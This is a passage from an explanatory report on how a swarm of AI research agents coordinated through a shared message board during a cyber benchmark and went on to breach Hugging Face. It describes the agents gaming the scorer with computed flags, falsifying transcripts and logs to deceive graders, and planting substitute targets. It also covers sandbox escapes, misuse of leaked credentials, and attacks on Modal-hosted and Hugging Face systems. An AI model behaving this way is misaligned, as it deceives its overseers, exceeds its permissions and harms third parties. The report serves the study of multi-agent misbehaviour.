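Adding the 5,161 files from the same week brings the total to about 75,000. Wijk and colleagues also give a lower figure of 63,363 "semantic messages", which they define as messages in any of their content categories. But 63,363 is the sum of only the first three rows, so it leaves out the coordination messages and the automated logs.

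The agents posted almost twice as many messages with information as with questions. The information category also includes greetings, thanks, warnings and status updates, so some questions may have gone unanswered.

The automated logs came from programs that agents had left running in the background. About half of the logs that Wijk and colleagues found tracked resets, in which an agent's sandbox suddenly went back to an earlier state. The researchers expect they missed many others, because agents made up a new format for almost every system they built.

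### Reading a message

At 21:13 on 9 July an agent called AIC71C posted a note to another agent. It was a single folder name, which breaks down like this:

| Part of the name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| zzNOTE | The usual "zz" prefix, followed by NOTE to mark the message as information |
| AIC71C | The sender |
| TO66040 | The addressee |
| OS2113 | The time, 21:13 UTC |
| created_root_zzMAILBOX_AIC71C_RESET | The sender has created a mailbox at the top level of the board |
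| please_post_shim_result_as_child_if_convenient | The request: put the result of a test in a folder inside that mailbox (a shim is a small piece of software that sits between two others) |
| rootlisting14MB | The reason: the list of top-level entries has grown to 14 megabytes |
| HOLD_ours | Unclear; probably the sender is pausing its own work for now |

Apart from the technical terms, this is ordinary and rather polite English, though the sender didn't explain which test it meant.

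AIC71C asked for the answer in its mailbox, but senders more often specified how the answer should begin. Agent 9180 ended a request to LIBRAW42535 with "REPLY_zzANSWER9180", and the answer began with that label. The board could not send notifications, so the label presumably made it easier for 9180 to find the answer among thousands of other entries. 9180 had asked for an attack that it believed LIBRAW42535 had developed. LIBRAW42535 replied that its attack was for a different piece of code, offered to review 9180's work instead, and gave a label for 9180 to use in its reply.

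AIC71C's note also shows a weakness in the message counts. It contains HOLD, a word agents used to coordinate their work, but counts as information because it opens with NOTE. It is also missing from the 24,778 messages that Wijk and colleagues classed as directed at a particular agent, because they included only messages that open as replies. They suspect that this rule misses many directed messages. The count of 3,810 coordination messages is probably much too low as well, since agents could give an order in the middle of a reply.

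### Names

Agents began using names on the first evening and usually based them on their tasks. For example, agents 23619B, 23619E and 23619F were probably all working on task 23619. These names made it easy for agents with the same task to recognise one another. Some of them formed what they called "exact task teams" to solve the task together or cheat on it.

Wijk and colleagues were unsure at first whether a name always belonged to the same agent. They mistook the name "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit to OpenAI, they had nearly all the relevant transcripts and could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. The names turned out to be mostly reliable, though agents occasionally confused one another.

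A lasting name could also help the agent itself. A reset wiped an agent's recent memory and the recent changes to its sandbox, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had evidently written but could not remember sending. Others started saving copies of their notes on the board in case they were reset too.

### How habits spread

Nobody designed these conventions or taught them to newcomers. An agent that found the board could see thousands of earlier messages and write its own in the same style. Biologists call coordination through traces left in a shared place stigmergy. They first used the term for termites building a nest. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) applies it to AI agents and cites the July board as a case. The term describes the spread of the conventions better than it describes the messages, which agents often addressed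 directly to one another.

Some of the agents' habits may also have come from training. OpenAI illustrates the channels that its models had improvised during training with an invented but typical message, in which an agent states its name, gives the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another. Many messages on the July board have a similar structure. OpenAI believes the habit developed from training with its official collaboration tool, where working with other agents helps.

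When two agents use the same convention, one may have copied it from the other, both may have invented it, or both may have learned it in training. The mailboxes are the best case for telling these explanations apart, because Wijk and colleagues could follow them almost from the start.

### The mailbox, invented twice

By the evening of 9 July, the board had become hard to read. To see its messages, an agent normally had to fetch the entire list of top-level entries, including many pieces of files. Other studies of large groups of agents describe the same difficulty. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026) argues that reading everything takes too many resources as agents interact with more of their peers at once, and that unread requests can then hold up the whole network.

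AIC71C's mailbox was an attempt to solve this. Messages inside it would not add to the top-level list, and AIC71C could check it without reading everything else, but no agent ever posted in it.

About five hours later, 23619E ran into the same problem. It considered creating a folder where others could leave messages, noted that this was not the existing convention, and decided to introduce it as a new one. It created "zzINBOX23619E" and posted a public note explaining how to use it. Minutes later it tried to put a message in 23619B's inbox, realised that the inbox did not exist, and posted the message at the top level as usual.

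Another five hours passed before 23619B left a message in 23619E's inbox. By 11 July, 23619B had created its own inbox, and 23619E's held 12 entries, some from 23619B and 23619F and some from 23619E itself.

The first clear case of copying came about eight hours after 23619E created its inbox. An agent called H3BLOSC had just set up an inbox too, and within about seven minutes another agent inspected it and decided to use "this new convention" because its own inbox would be shorter than the full list. That second agent created "zzINBOX_CURR25167X", which eventually held 124 entries. In total, Wijk and colleagues count 19,504 messages that involved mailboxes.

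In the transcripts, the agent behind CURR25167X looked at an existing inbox, described it as a convention and imitated it. 23619E, by contrast, believed it was departing from the existing practice and chose a different word from AIC71C, so Wijk and colleagues think it had the idea independently. They can't be certain, because 23619E could have seen the earlier mailbox in the list without mentioning it.

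Similar names alone would be weak evidence. The researchers Barrie and Törnberg argue that behaviour which seems to emerge in a group of agents can look exactly like something the models picked up from their training data. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), which reconstructs a different episode, in which agents coordinated through a public wiki, answers this objection only in part. Some of the wiki agents used a marker taken from a task written in May 2026, so they cannot have learned the marker itself in training, but they may well have learned the tendency to create such markers.

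The objection has some force for the July board. Email inboxes come up often in a language model's training data, so two copies of the same model with the same problem could easily arrive at the same solution and even the same word for it. The agents may already have had the idea of an inbox and learned from each other mainly that others on this board were using them.

### Holds, vetoes and owners

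As more agents worked on the same things, they began to get in each other's way. Two agents could change the same shared file at the same time, or one could ruin another's test. The agents developed a small vocabulary to prevent this:

- HOLD asked others to wait, or announced that the sender was waiting.
- GO gave permission to proceed.
- VETO objected to a plan, and STOP called for work to end.
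- The owner of a shared item was the agent responsible for it, and sometimes the only one allowed to change it.

Nothing technical enforced these words, so they worked only if other agents read them and chose to comply, as many did. One agent noticed that others were ignoring a hold and decided to respect it anyway.

In one case the rules worked well. A team of five agents, whom Wijk and colleagues call A to E, had built a modified copy of a target program and stored it in the cache. When the copy disappeared, its owner, B, did not respond. D had its own copy and tested it in the meantime, but hesitated to upload it because only one agent was supposed to write to the item. "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" it asked itself.

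D then looked for a precedent. C had earlier waited before stepping in, so D did the same, announcing a countdown. When it ended without a veto, D uploaded its copy. B eventually came back, thanked D for taking over, and said that it would watch the target instead of writing.

D had no manager to ask and no written procedure, so it worked out what to do from the team's rule, what the others would probably want and what C had done before. This is probably the best evidence that the agents could apply their conventions with some judgement, although it is a single case that the researchers chose because it was striking.

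Another agent followed the same procedure but gave the others little chance to object. It posted a riskier plan, said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it, and waited only about 40 seconds. Nobody replied in that time, so the agent noted that there had been no veto and carried on.

A veto only works if the other agents check the board before the deadline, and agents don't necessarily check again without a reason. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* describes experiments in which agents shared a storage space and had tasks that depended on one another, but weren't told that other agents existed. One model coordinated in 50 out of 50 trials when its instructions included a line about checking the workspace again before submitting, and in 1 out of 50 without that line. The July agents were different models in a different setting, so these rates can't be assumed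 to apply to them, but silence after 40 seconds is weak evidence that anyone agreed.

Sometimes agents ignored or missed a hold. One agent discovered that another agent had overwritten a shared repository despite its HOLD, so a job that was about to run would do the wrong thing. It suspected the other agent was reckless or malicious, and decided to restore the right version and post a VETO.

The conventions could also make an agent less careful. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service reasoned that it was free to see what they gave access to, because there were no holds on them and the board did not prohibit their use outside Hugging Face. It treated a rule for avoiding collisions between agents as permission, which no agent on the board had the authority to give.

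### Signed messages

All these conventions depended on names, but anyone could post under any name. At around 07:00 on 13 July, an agent admitted on the board that it had confused two names, accidentally posted as another agent, and set off an action that should not have happened. A different agent wondered whether someone might be doing this on purpose, since "names can be posted by anyone".

As a solution, an agent called CDA23 announced that future GO messages would need a cryptographic signature. Signing uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The signing agent keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key, under its name. It uses the private key to compute a code from the text of each message and adds the code to the end. Anyone with the public key can check that the code matches the message and that only the holder of the private key could have produced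 the code.

CDA23 posted its public key at 07:33, and 19 agents had posted keys by 09:51. By the end of the day, these agents had sent 429 signed messages. CDA23 sent 90 of them, and the five most active signers, including CDA23, sent about 60%. Three agents signed only one message each.

That is well under 1% of all the messages on the board, but most of the others were posted before the scheme existed, so the comparison is a little unfair. Some agents also intended to sign only important messages. One that had seen CDA23's scheme created keys to use only for high-stakes approvals and acknowledgements.

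Several agents checked signatures. One verified CDA23's first signed message and two later ones, then reported on the board that the signatures were valid. Another saw a message that appeared to come from an agent called FRESHX, considered verifying the signature, but ran the script without doing so. It then told the board it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation. An unchecked signature can be worse than none because it makes a forged message look trustworthy.

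Even a careful check could show only that two messages came from the holder of the same key, not that this agent had any right to the name. If an impostor had been the first to post a key under someone else's name, its messages would have passed the check.

Wijk and colleagues did not find CDA23's transcript, so they could not read its reasons for setting up the scheme. They believe its main aim was to let agents prove who they were when they issued a HOLD, GO or VETO. This is plausible because CDA23 was one of the most important coordinators that day and had the most to lose from forged orders.

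### A coordinator nobody appointed

The board's best-documented leader was the newcomer that took over PHASEONE10841's notes on the first morning. It introduced itself to the founder at about 08:30 on 9 July. The two had the same task, so it called itself PHASEONE[big] to help others tell them apart. ("[big]" replaces part of the name that OpenAI removed before publication.) It asked for the founder's full notes and promised to give credit and collaborate.

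PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer, PHASEONE[big], had enough budget left to take over the research. It compressed its notes and posted them in pieces, which allowed the work to continue beyond its own budget. The notes covered its findings and the projects under way. PHASEONE[big] immediately crossed one item off its list because PHASEONE10841 had already inspected the relevant code.

PHASEONE[big] soon decided not to do everything itself. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," it wrote in its chain of thought. The remark lends some support to Eryk Salvaggio's argument that copies of a model tend to repeat each other's work, though here one copy noticed the duplication and tried to address it.

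At 09:41, one agent told another which parts of a system it was examining and suggested which parts the other should take. Forty minutes later, it gave a third agent a separate area, told it to stay out of the first two, and specified where to report. By about 13:00 it had sent 31 assignments, and it eventually sent hundreds. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to others. Some came to own entire projects, and a few had the job of recruiting other agents for risky tests.

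Wijk and colleagues estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from nearly 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. These figures are rough because the researchers had to compare two ways of deciding what counts as an assignment.

In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big], directly or through other agents. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half. Agents that received an assignment did not necessarily carry it out or succeed. For example, PHASEONE[big] put an agent called US58 in charge of studying the resets, and US58 tried many approaches but made little further progress.

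PHASEONE[big] was therefore influential, but it did not run the board. Many agents were already working on its projects before it began to organise them, and even at its peak about four out of five assignments came from other agents. It had only a minor part in directing the attack on Hugging Face. An agent called MARB051 set up a place on the board for that work, and JAN183411 and LILY were among those that divided the agents into "lanes", each with its own part of the attack. The attack's main coordinators left in the mass exit of 12 July, and the next day CDA23 was giving instructions to the remaining agents.

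## What the agents worked on together and what it achieved

PHASEONE[big] and the other coordinators mostly assigned work meant to get past a check that OpenAI was not running. By the end of the first night, the agents could produce the correct flag for any task in the test. They spent the next four days trying to make it look as if they had found the flags by solving the tasks.

### The flag they could calculate

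ExploitGym calculates each flag from details of the task and a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows the formula and the seed can work out the flags without attacking anything. Within an hour of the board's first message, an agent named c03220 suggested that OpenAI was still using the default seed. Another agent, V8SAME, later extracted the real flag from its own target and found it matched the calculated one. Wijk and colleagues say the agents had this universal cheat within four hours.

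The agents now had an answer even for impossible tasks, but they expected the judge described in the ExploitGym paper to reject it. They called this kind of judge "causal" because it would check how an agent had obtained its flag. They also thought it would look for the flag's first appearance in the transcript, so merely seeing its calculated flag might make an agent fail, even if it later staged a convincing capture. Agents in this position called themselves "poisoned", and others sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their flags.

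OpenAI's scorer had no such judge, so, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the calculated flag. OpenAI called the episode a "failed metagame" in which the agents did all this work without improving their scores, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*.

Some agents may have submitted the calculated flag anyway. One called 49903 seems to have planned to, since it put the chance that the flag was correct at over 90% and dropped a riskier trick minutes before submitting. The investigators did not look closely at what agents submitted. OpenAI's results suggest that few submitted a calculated flag, because a scorer that only compared flags would have accepted it, yet nearly all the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. But OpenAI may have left such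 answers out of its count. The mass exit of 12 July probably also stopped many agents before they could submit anything.

Each agent's run ended when it submitted a flag, so no agent could discover the mistake by trying. One reliable report that a calculated flag had passed could have saved the others days of work.

### Three ways to disguise a cheat

A poisoned agent had two problems. It had to make it look as if it had captured the flag through the assigned flaw, and it had to hide the fact that it had already seen the flag. The agents pursued three lines of work, which Wijk and colleagues compare as follows:

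| Line of work | Could it fake a proper capture? | Could it hide an earlier look at the flag? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the target with an easier version | Yes | No |
| Alter transcripts and logs | Yes | Only if agents could change entries already made |
| Interfere with the scorer | Yes | Yes |

During the first hours, most messages were about real solutions to the tasks, although the agents were not meant to cooperate on those either. By 10 July, most were about disguising a cheat. Wijk and colleagues believe these three lines of work made up most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began.

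**Replacing the target.** The agents modified many target programs so that an agent really could attack them through the assigned flaw, and got the modified versions into Artifactory's cache. An agent posted the first bundle of code for doing this at around 17:00 on 9 July, and by the investigators' measure it was the most influential post on the board. The agents then needed the test to fetch a target again so that it would load their version. Some tried to force this by taking down their own targets, which could leave them with nothing to attack. Wijk and colleagues never saw the swap succeed.

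The investigators also doubt that the plan could have worked, because the test might never have fetched a target from that cache. OpenAI, however, confirms that an agent placed a substitute in the cache under a trusted name, and writes that the test could have run the substitute if it had created or restarted a target at that point. OpenAI found no evidence that any system did so. Since OpenAI knows its own infrastructure best, the plan was probably more plausible than the investigators thought.

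On 19 July, six days after the end of the period studied, an agent got much the same result by a different method and took control of the container that held its own target. OpenAI began stopping the runs within an hour. OpenAI does not say whether this agent had used any of the earlier work on replacement targets.

**Altering the records.** On the afternoon of 9 July, an agent called GSTX[big] announced that it could insert false text into the recorded output of its commands. Other agents confirmed that this worked and improved the method. By the morning of 11 July, agents could make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least a dozen agents helped develop these methods and nearly a hundred reproduced them, leaving small tests in about 7% of the transcripts.

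An agent might have used this to fake a capture, for example by appearing to run a plausible attack and inserting the calculated flag as its result. Many agents seem to have doubted that this would work. The method also affected only new entries, so it could not help an agent that was already poisoned. The agents could edit some logs inside their own sandboxes, but they usually realised that a scorer would rely on records kept elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues found no case before the end of 13 July in which an agent changed earlier entries in its real transcript.

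**Studying the scorer.** On 9 July, 49903 proposed a way to find out what happened after an agent submitted. The agent would leave behind a small program, which the others called a trip-wire, that messaged the board when something read the flag. Several agents set off their own trip-wires by accident and apologised for the false alarms. The real scorer triggered a few messages that morning, but most of these showed only that some process had read the flag.

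Interest then faded until PHASEONE[big] assigned agents to revive the project. They recruited others that were about to finish. Many attempts failed on 10 July, but early on 11 July an agent called URI23816B succeeded with technical help from at least half a dozen others. Its trip-wire sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer, and later agents used this to aim their own trip-wires more precisely.

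This information about OpenAI's system was accurate, but it could not correct the agents' main mistake. Agents who saw a message that something had read the flag still could not tell whether a judge would also read the transcript. The agents running the project had also hoped to learn whether a volunteer passed or failed. That could have exposed the mistake if the volunteer had submitted a calculated flag. Wijk and colleagues report no such result, though they could not determine how the last attempt they found turned out.

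### Internet access and the resets

The agents also worked on problems that affected all three projects. One was internet access, which they already had through Artifactory, but only awkwardly. At 03:32 on 9 July, an agent posted instructions for breaking into a computing environment that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, to run CyberGym, a test very similar to ExploitGym. Five hours later, agents were running their own programs there. Modal's own platform remained secure. The rented environment gave the agents much freer access to the internet and later became a base for the attack on Hugging Face.

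The agents also used leaked credentials to take over an account at another online service, where they stored files that would have been cumbersome to send through folder names.

The resets were harder to deal with. Early on 9 July, an agent called 10147 reported that its sandbox had crashed and returned to an earlier state, and that its target seemed to be running again too. This interested the agents working on replacement targets, because a reset might make the test load their version. Poisoned agents were also interested because a reset erased the most recent part of a transcript, which might include the moment the agent saw its flag.

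An agent called 62370 urged another, 53927, to try to cause a reset. Agent 53927 announced the experiment and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, other agents had concluded that the damage was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the experiment.

The agents then tried to explain the resets that were happening anyway. They first suspected a memory shortage, but dropped the idea when agents using little memory also reported resets. After a wave of resets on the evening of 9 July, an agent called OUR057A decided that the resets followed a regular schedule and told the agents working on replacement targets to prepare for the next one. Other agents quickly pointed out that the prediction was wrong.

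Two larger waves around the night of 10 July caught them unprepared. Another agent, ARC23991NEW, measured the time between these waves and predicted that the next would come after a similar interval. It persuaded several agents to speed up their plans. One of them was URI23816B, which was preparing its trip-wire. No wave came at the predicted time.

An agent called NEWSIG took a more careful approach. It set up a program that posted regular signals to the board, so a break would show when a reset had happened. It designed the signals to distinguish between several possible explanations. The signals stopped early on 12 July and apparently revealed a minor detail of how resets worked, though Wijk and colleagues did not confirm this.

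There is weak evidence that the agents' own tampering caused some of the resets. If so, they were partly trying to forecast side effects of their other projects, and the timing of past waves was a poor guide to the next one.

### How the work led to Hugging Face

The attack began as a search for information. On 8 July, agents asked on the board for public test material stored at Hugging Face. Around 08:00 on 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset there that contained records of another AI model, GLM-5, attempting CyberGym tasks. It thought the records might be useful and asked the other agents for Hugging Face credentials.

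An agent called 38148c took up the search and, around 09:40 on 10 July, posted working credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users and were exposed on the public internet. Wijk and colleagues write that the agent found two, whereas OpenAI counts 14 and says that all of them gave both read and write access. Neither explains the difference. OpenAI's figure is probably more complete, because Wijk and colleagues added some of this episode after they had left OpenAI's premises and could no longer check the transcripts.

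For the rest of that day, the agents made little progress. They requested access to private datasets and got a few approvals, but Hugging Face rejected some of their requests as coming from bots. They also tried to open accounts, apparently without success.

At around 04:40 on 11 July, agent 38148c made the first breach by uploading a malicious dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to disclose internal files, including credentials for the company's systems. After another agent reproduced this and posted it on the board, the share of the 533 agents already established there who were involved in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. By the afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. About 700 agents took part in all, though some may have done so only briefly.

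Around 16:00, JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours later. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

None of this is known to have helped the agents with the scorer. On 12 July they did obtain a large private CyberGym file, the kind of material they had been looking for, but Wijk and colleagues describe a lack of results relevant to tricking scorers. PHASEONE[big] thought that Hugging Face might host the ExploitGym targets, which would finally let the agents swap in their own versions. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it seems to have dropped the idea.

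The attack was already slowing when Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. That day, an agent changed a private source repository and proposed merging the change, but the change never reached a Hugging Face product.

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compares the incident to what the sociologist Robert Merton called innovation, in which someone who cannot reach a goal by permitted means finds other means. The comparison fits the calculated flag well but the attack less so, because by then the agents had already found another means that would have worked and were trying to get around an imagined obstacle.

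OpenAI's statement that the collective "successfully completed its objectives" is fair for the break-in but not for the work that led to it. The agents wanted a general way to get a cheat past the judge, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that they never found one in the period studied. OpenAI's statement about the agents' scores supports this conclusion.

### Did working together help?

Wijk and colleagues claim that the group reached milestones beyond a single agent. They caution in a footnote that, without further experiments, it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were, or how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

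The trip-wires are the best evidence that coordination mattered, because a single agent could not have used the information from its own trip-wire, however much time or skill it had. Dangerous experiments were also useful only in a group. When 53927 disappeared, the others learned not to repeat its test. If it had been working alone, its work would have ended there and no agent would have learned from the test.

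The shared tools also mattered, mainly because they spread what one agent had discovered. At least three agents seem to have altered their transcripts before GSTX[big] did, but their methods did not spread. One of them stopped running about 22 seconds after it succeeded, probably because it had crashed something, and the other two don't appear to have posted ready-to-use code. GSTX[big] did post such code, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had altered their own records.

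The discovery in this episode did not depend on the board, since several agents made it separately. On 11 July, one agent developed a method within half an hour of another publishing a different one that did much the same thing. OpenAI also reports that two agents independently broke out of their sandboxes into the surrounding virtual machine on 9 July. A single agent could therefore have done some of the July work.

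Two agents made three of the main breakthroughs in the attack on Hugging Face. 38148c found both the credentials and the first way in, and JAN183411 took the next big step. But 38148c was responding to a request on the board, and hundreds of others could use its discoveries within hours. Nobody has worked out how much the last few hundred participants added.

Despite these gains, the agents' reset forecasts failed, and they spent effort trying to deceive a judge that did not exist. A single agent could have made the same mistake about the judge, because every agent received the same instructions. But the board may have made the mistake harder to correct. PHASEONE10841 told its successor that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL" as if this were an established fact, and agents steered newcomers away from the one answer that would have passed. An agent working alone that had calculated its flag and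 was running out of time might have submitted it.

A group of agents can do worse than a single agent with the same information. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), to which Wijk and colleagues link, describes a test in which four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, and each agent also had private information that mattered for the right one. Groups running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups on the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

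The July agents faced a different problem, because as far as anyone knows none of them had the decisive fact. Another Anthropic experiment is more relevant. In it, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of their work the same name, which supports Eryk Salvaggio's point that copies of a model approach problems alike and may repeat one another's mistakes.

### Groups compared with single agents

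A large group can achieve more than a single agent because it does more computation. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* describes a research system of several agents that outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test, but used 3.75 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A fair comparison has to give the group and the single agent the same amount of computation.

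Anthropic also ran the experiment closest to the July board. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. For comparison, it assigned other agents to separate parts of the code and did not let them communicate. With Claude Mythos Preview, the agents with the forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million.

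Most of this advantage may come from where the agents looked. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code, and Anthropic had restricted the independent agents to that code. When the company counted only flaws in the core code, the two methods seemed to find a similar number per token. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the group was not merely repeating the independent agents' work. But the group could both communicate and choose where to search, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

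Finding flaws is also easy to divide, because one agent's failure does not spoil another's work. Anthropic had other groups of agents build a computer game, which required their work to fit together, and the results were consistently poor. Agents on two older models often made conflicting changes. Agents on most of the newer models avoided this by hardly ever working on the same files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 shared much of their work and still combined most of it.

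Studies that hold computation equal are generally less favourable to groups:

- Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. The best predictor of whether a group would help was how well a single agent already did. Above a certain level, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result.
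- Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested questions that take several steps of reasoning. With the same number of thinking tokens, single agents did as well as groups or better.
- *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a tie on 134 simulated household tasks. The team and the single agent each solved 74%, even when the team had two to three times as much computation.

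These results may not apply directly to the July attack. The limit that Kim, Gu and colleagues found applies to agents that already do well alone, but no agent had ever solved most of the tasks discussed on the board. Tran and Kiela expect groups to become competitive when a single agent can no longer make good use of everything in its working memory. That could well have been true of the agents in the attack, which ran for days, produced millions of tokens and sometimes lost their recent memory in a reset. The board gave them a record outside their own memories, which an agent in a short laboratory test has little need for.

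*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), an earlier analysis of 180 combinations, found that coordination greatly improved performance on tasks that agents could split up and do at the same time, but reduced it on tasks where each step depended on the last. The July agents did both kinds of work. Hundreds of them could search for exposed credentials at once, but a working replacement target was useless until there was a way to load it.

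*PACE* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between such studies to the tasks they use and to what they hold equal. Kim, Gu and colleagues gave agents the same number of rounds of work, whereas Tran and Kiela gave them the same number of thinking tokens. In Tran and Kiela's data, groups did better only at 100 thinking tokens, which was too few for either side to finish reasoning. At 500 tokens, single agents did better. The result of a study of the July agents could therefore depend on how it measured equal effort.

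*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) tried to recreate the incident but has so far reproduced only its beginning. Half of the agents had tasks they could not finish, and the setup mentioned a shared board without telling anyone to use it. Agents asked for help there, but the 233 agents that held a key had no reason to open the board and none did, so no keys were shared. In July, by contrast, V8SAME had obtained a real flag and was on the board to confirm c03220's theory.

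*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) examined what such agents could do if someone gave them a worthwhile problem. The experiment succeeded where the same team's earlier tools had failed. This is encouraging for groups of agents, but a comparison with those tools doesn't show whether a group would outperform a single agent with the same model and budget.

### The comparison that is missing

To find out whether coordination made the difference in July, researchers would need to run the same model on the same tasks in a securely closed environment, with the same total number of tokens and the same instructions about the scorer. They could compare four arrangements:

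- one agent that has the entire budget;
- many agents that cannot communicate, whose best results the researchers collect at the end;
- many agents that can read and add to a shared store of notes and tools, but cannot send one another requests or assignments;
- many agents with a full message board.

The researchers would choose milestones in advance, such as a working replacement target or a correct description of the scorer, and record how much computation each arrangement needed to reach them. If the silent agents did as well as those with a board, the number of attempts would explain the July results better than cooperation does. If agents with only the shared store did as well as those with the full board, the benefit would have come mainly from the pooled tools, and the assignments, vetoes and recruiters would have added little. If the full board did clearly better than the other arrangements,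 that would support Wijk and colleagues.

Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with a correct description of the scorer. Otherwise, the experiment could reward a group for rapid progress on unnecessary work.

OpenAI has deactivated the research model, so outsiders could at best use GPT-5.6 Sol, which behaved similarly enough to join the attack but made up only a small part of it. OpenAI may already have the data for a rougher comparison, because most of the tens of thousands of agents it launched in July never used the board. Their transcripts could show how often an agent working alone calculated its flag, altered its records or built a replacement target. Agents with harder tasks and larger budgets were more likely to find the board, so researchers would have to compare agents with the same task and a similar budget. Even then, the agents that found the board may have been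 better at exploring in the first place.

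## Why the agents worked for one another and did not stop

The coordination depended on agents spending days on one another's problems and sometimes risking their own tasks. OpenAI and the outside investigators agree that these agents were cheating, but disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. It is even harder to say why the agents helped each other.

### What they wanted from Hugging Face

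OpenAI treats the attack as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend. In its account, the agents thought Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks and went there to get them. Wijk and colleagues think most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could get a cheat past it.

Their main evidence is an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July, the busiest hour for joining. An AI model read the transcripts and tagged every reason it found:

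| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the target | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

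The tags add up to 367, so the average agent had between three and four reasons. At least 86 agents must have been interested both in the scorer and in solutions or records. When the model had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60%, solutions or records for about 30%, and everything else, including helping peers, for only about 10%.

These figures support the investigators' reading but don't prove it. An agent might want a record of another agent's attempt because it could contain a working attack, or because it could show how a scorer had judged the attempt. Wijk and colleagues, who had no time to inspect the labels in detail, say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The sample also comes from a single hour, more than three hours after the first breach, so these agents may have had different reasons from the agents that began the attack.

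A better argument for the investigators' view is that the agents could already calculate every flag, so they had no need to steal them. Many were also confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But an agent that was less sure still had a reason to look for one, because a working attack through the assigned flaw would have satisfied even the judge it feared. The two reports may partly disagree about what counts as a solution.

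OpenAI's reading fits the earlier events better. On 13 May, an agent needed a missing protein file and thought the exercise might have come from Hugging Face, so it searched there using a login token that someone had left exposed on the internet. On 8 July, agents asked on the board for test material stored on Hugging Face. By 11 July, the agents had spent two days trying to disguise their cheating, and the scorer had become their main concern.

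Some agents had hardly any plan. JAN183411, the first to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server, knew that another agent had already searched the GLM-5 records for its task and found nothing. It thought that there might be other records somewhere and that it had enough budget left to "help broader ecosystem".

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Dwarkesh Patel compares the agents that joined late to people who come across a riot and decide to flip a bus too. His guest, Ajeya Cotra, agrees there was a little of that and says most of the attackers seem to have been fairly new arrivals that found a project under way and joined it.

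### The volunteers and their recruiters

The experiments in which agents put their own tasks at risk have attracted more attention than anything else they did for one another. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) lists "They sacrificed their own" as its second item, and the agents used the word "sacrifice" too. An agent that set a trip-wire might stop the scorer from running properly and fail its task, and one that took down its own target might never get it back.

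PHASEONE[big] assigned several long-running agents to find volunteers. These recruiters looked mainly for agents with little budget left, since those had the least to lose. This made sense for the group, but it meant that the agents taking the risk would soon be gone, while the recruiters and coordinators would still be there to use the results.

Agent 53927 disappeared on 9 July while trying to cause a reset. Agent 62370 had told it to make a backup, announce its exact method and then go ahead, and had openly mentioned the risk to its small remaining budget. The message is labelled as an answer and contains the words "yes please", so 53927 may have offered first. Its transcript ends right after the experiment. A successful reset might have helped 53927 itself, and Wijk and colleagues do not quote its reasoning, so this could have been more a gamble than a sacrifice.

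KAM1196A promised to run a dangerous experiment because, it wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Later it asked for two more hours to work on its own task. A recruiter called ARVO36861B replied that KAM1196A was already poisoned and had no score to lose, but the information would save hundreds of others, and asked it to keep its promise.

KAM1196A then did what it called an "emotional check". Its gut feeling was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it thought fairness and its earlier promise were reasons to go ahead. It also reasoned that the value to the others was high and its own prospects were poor. It decided to keep its promise, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did.

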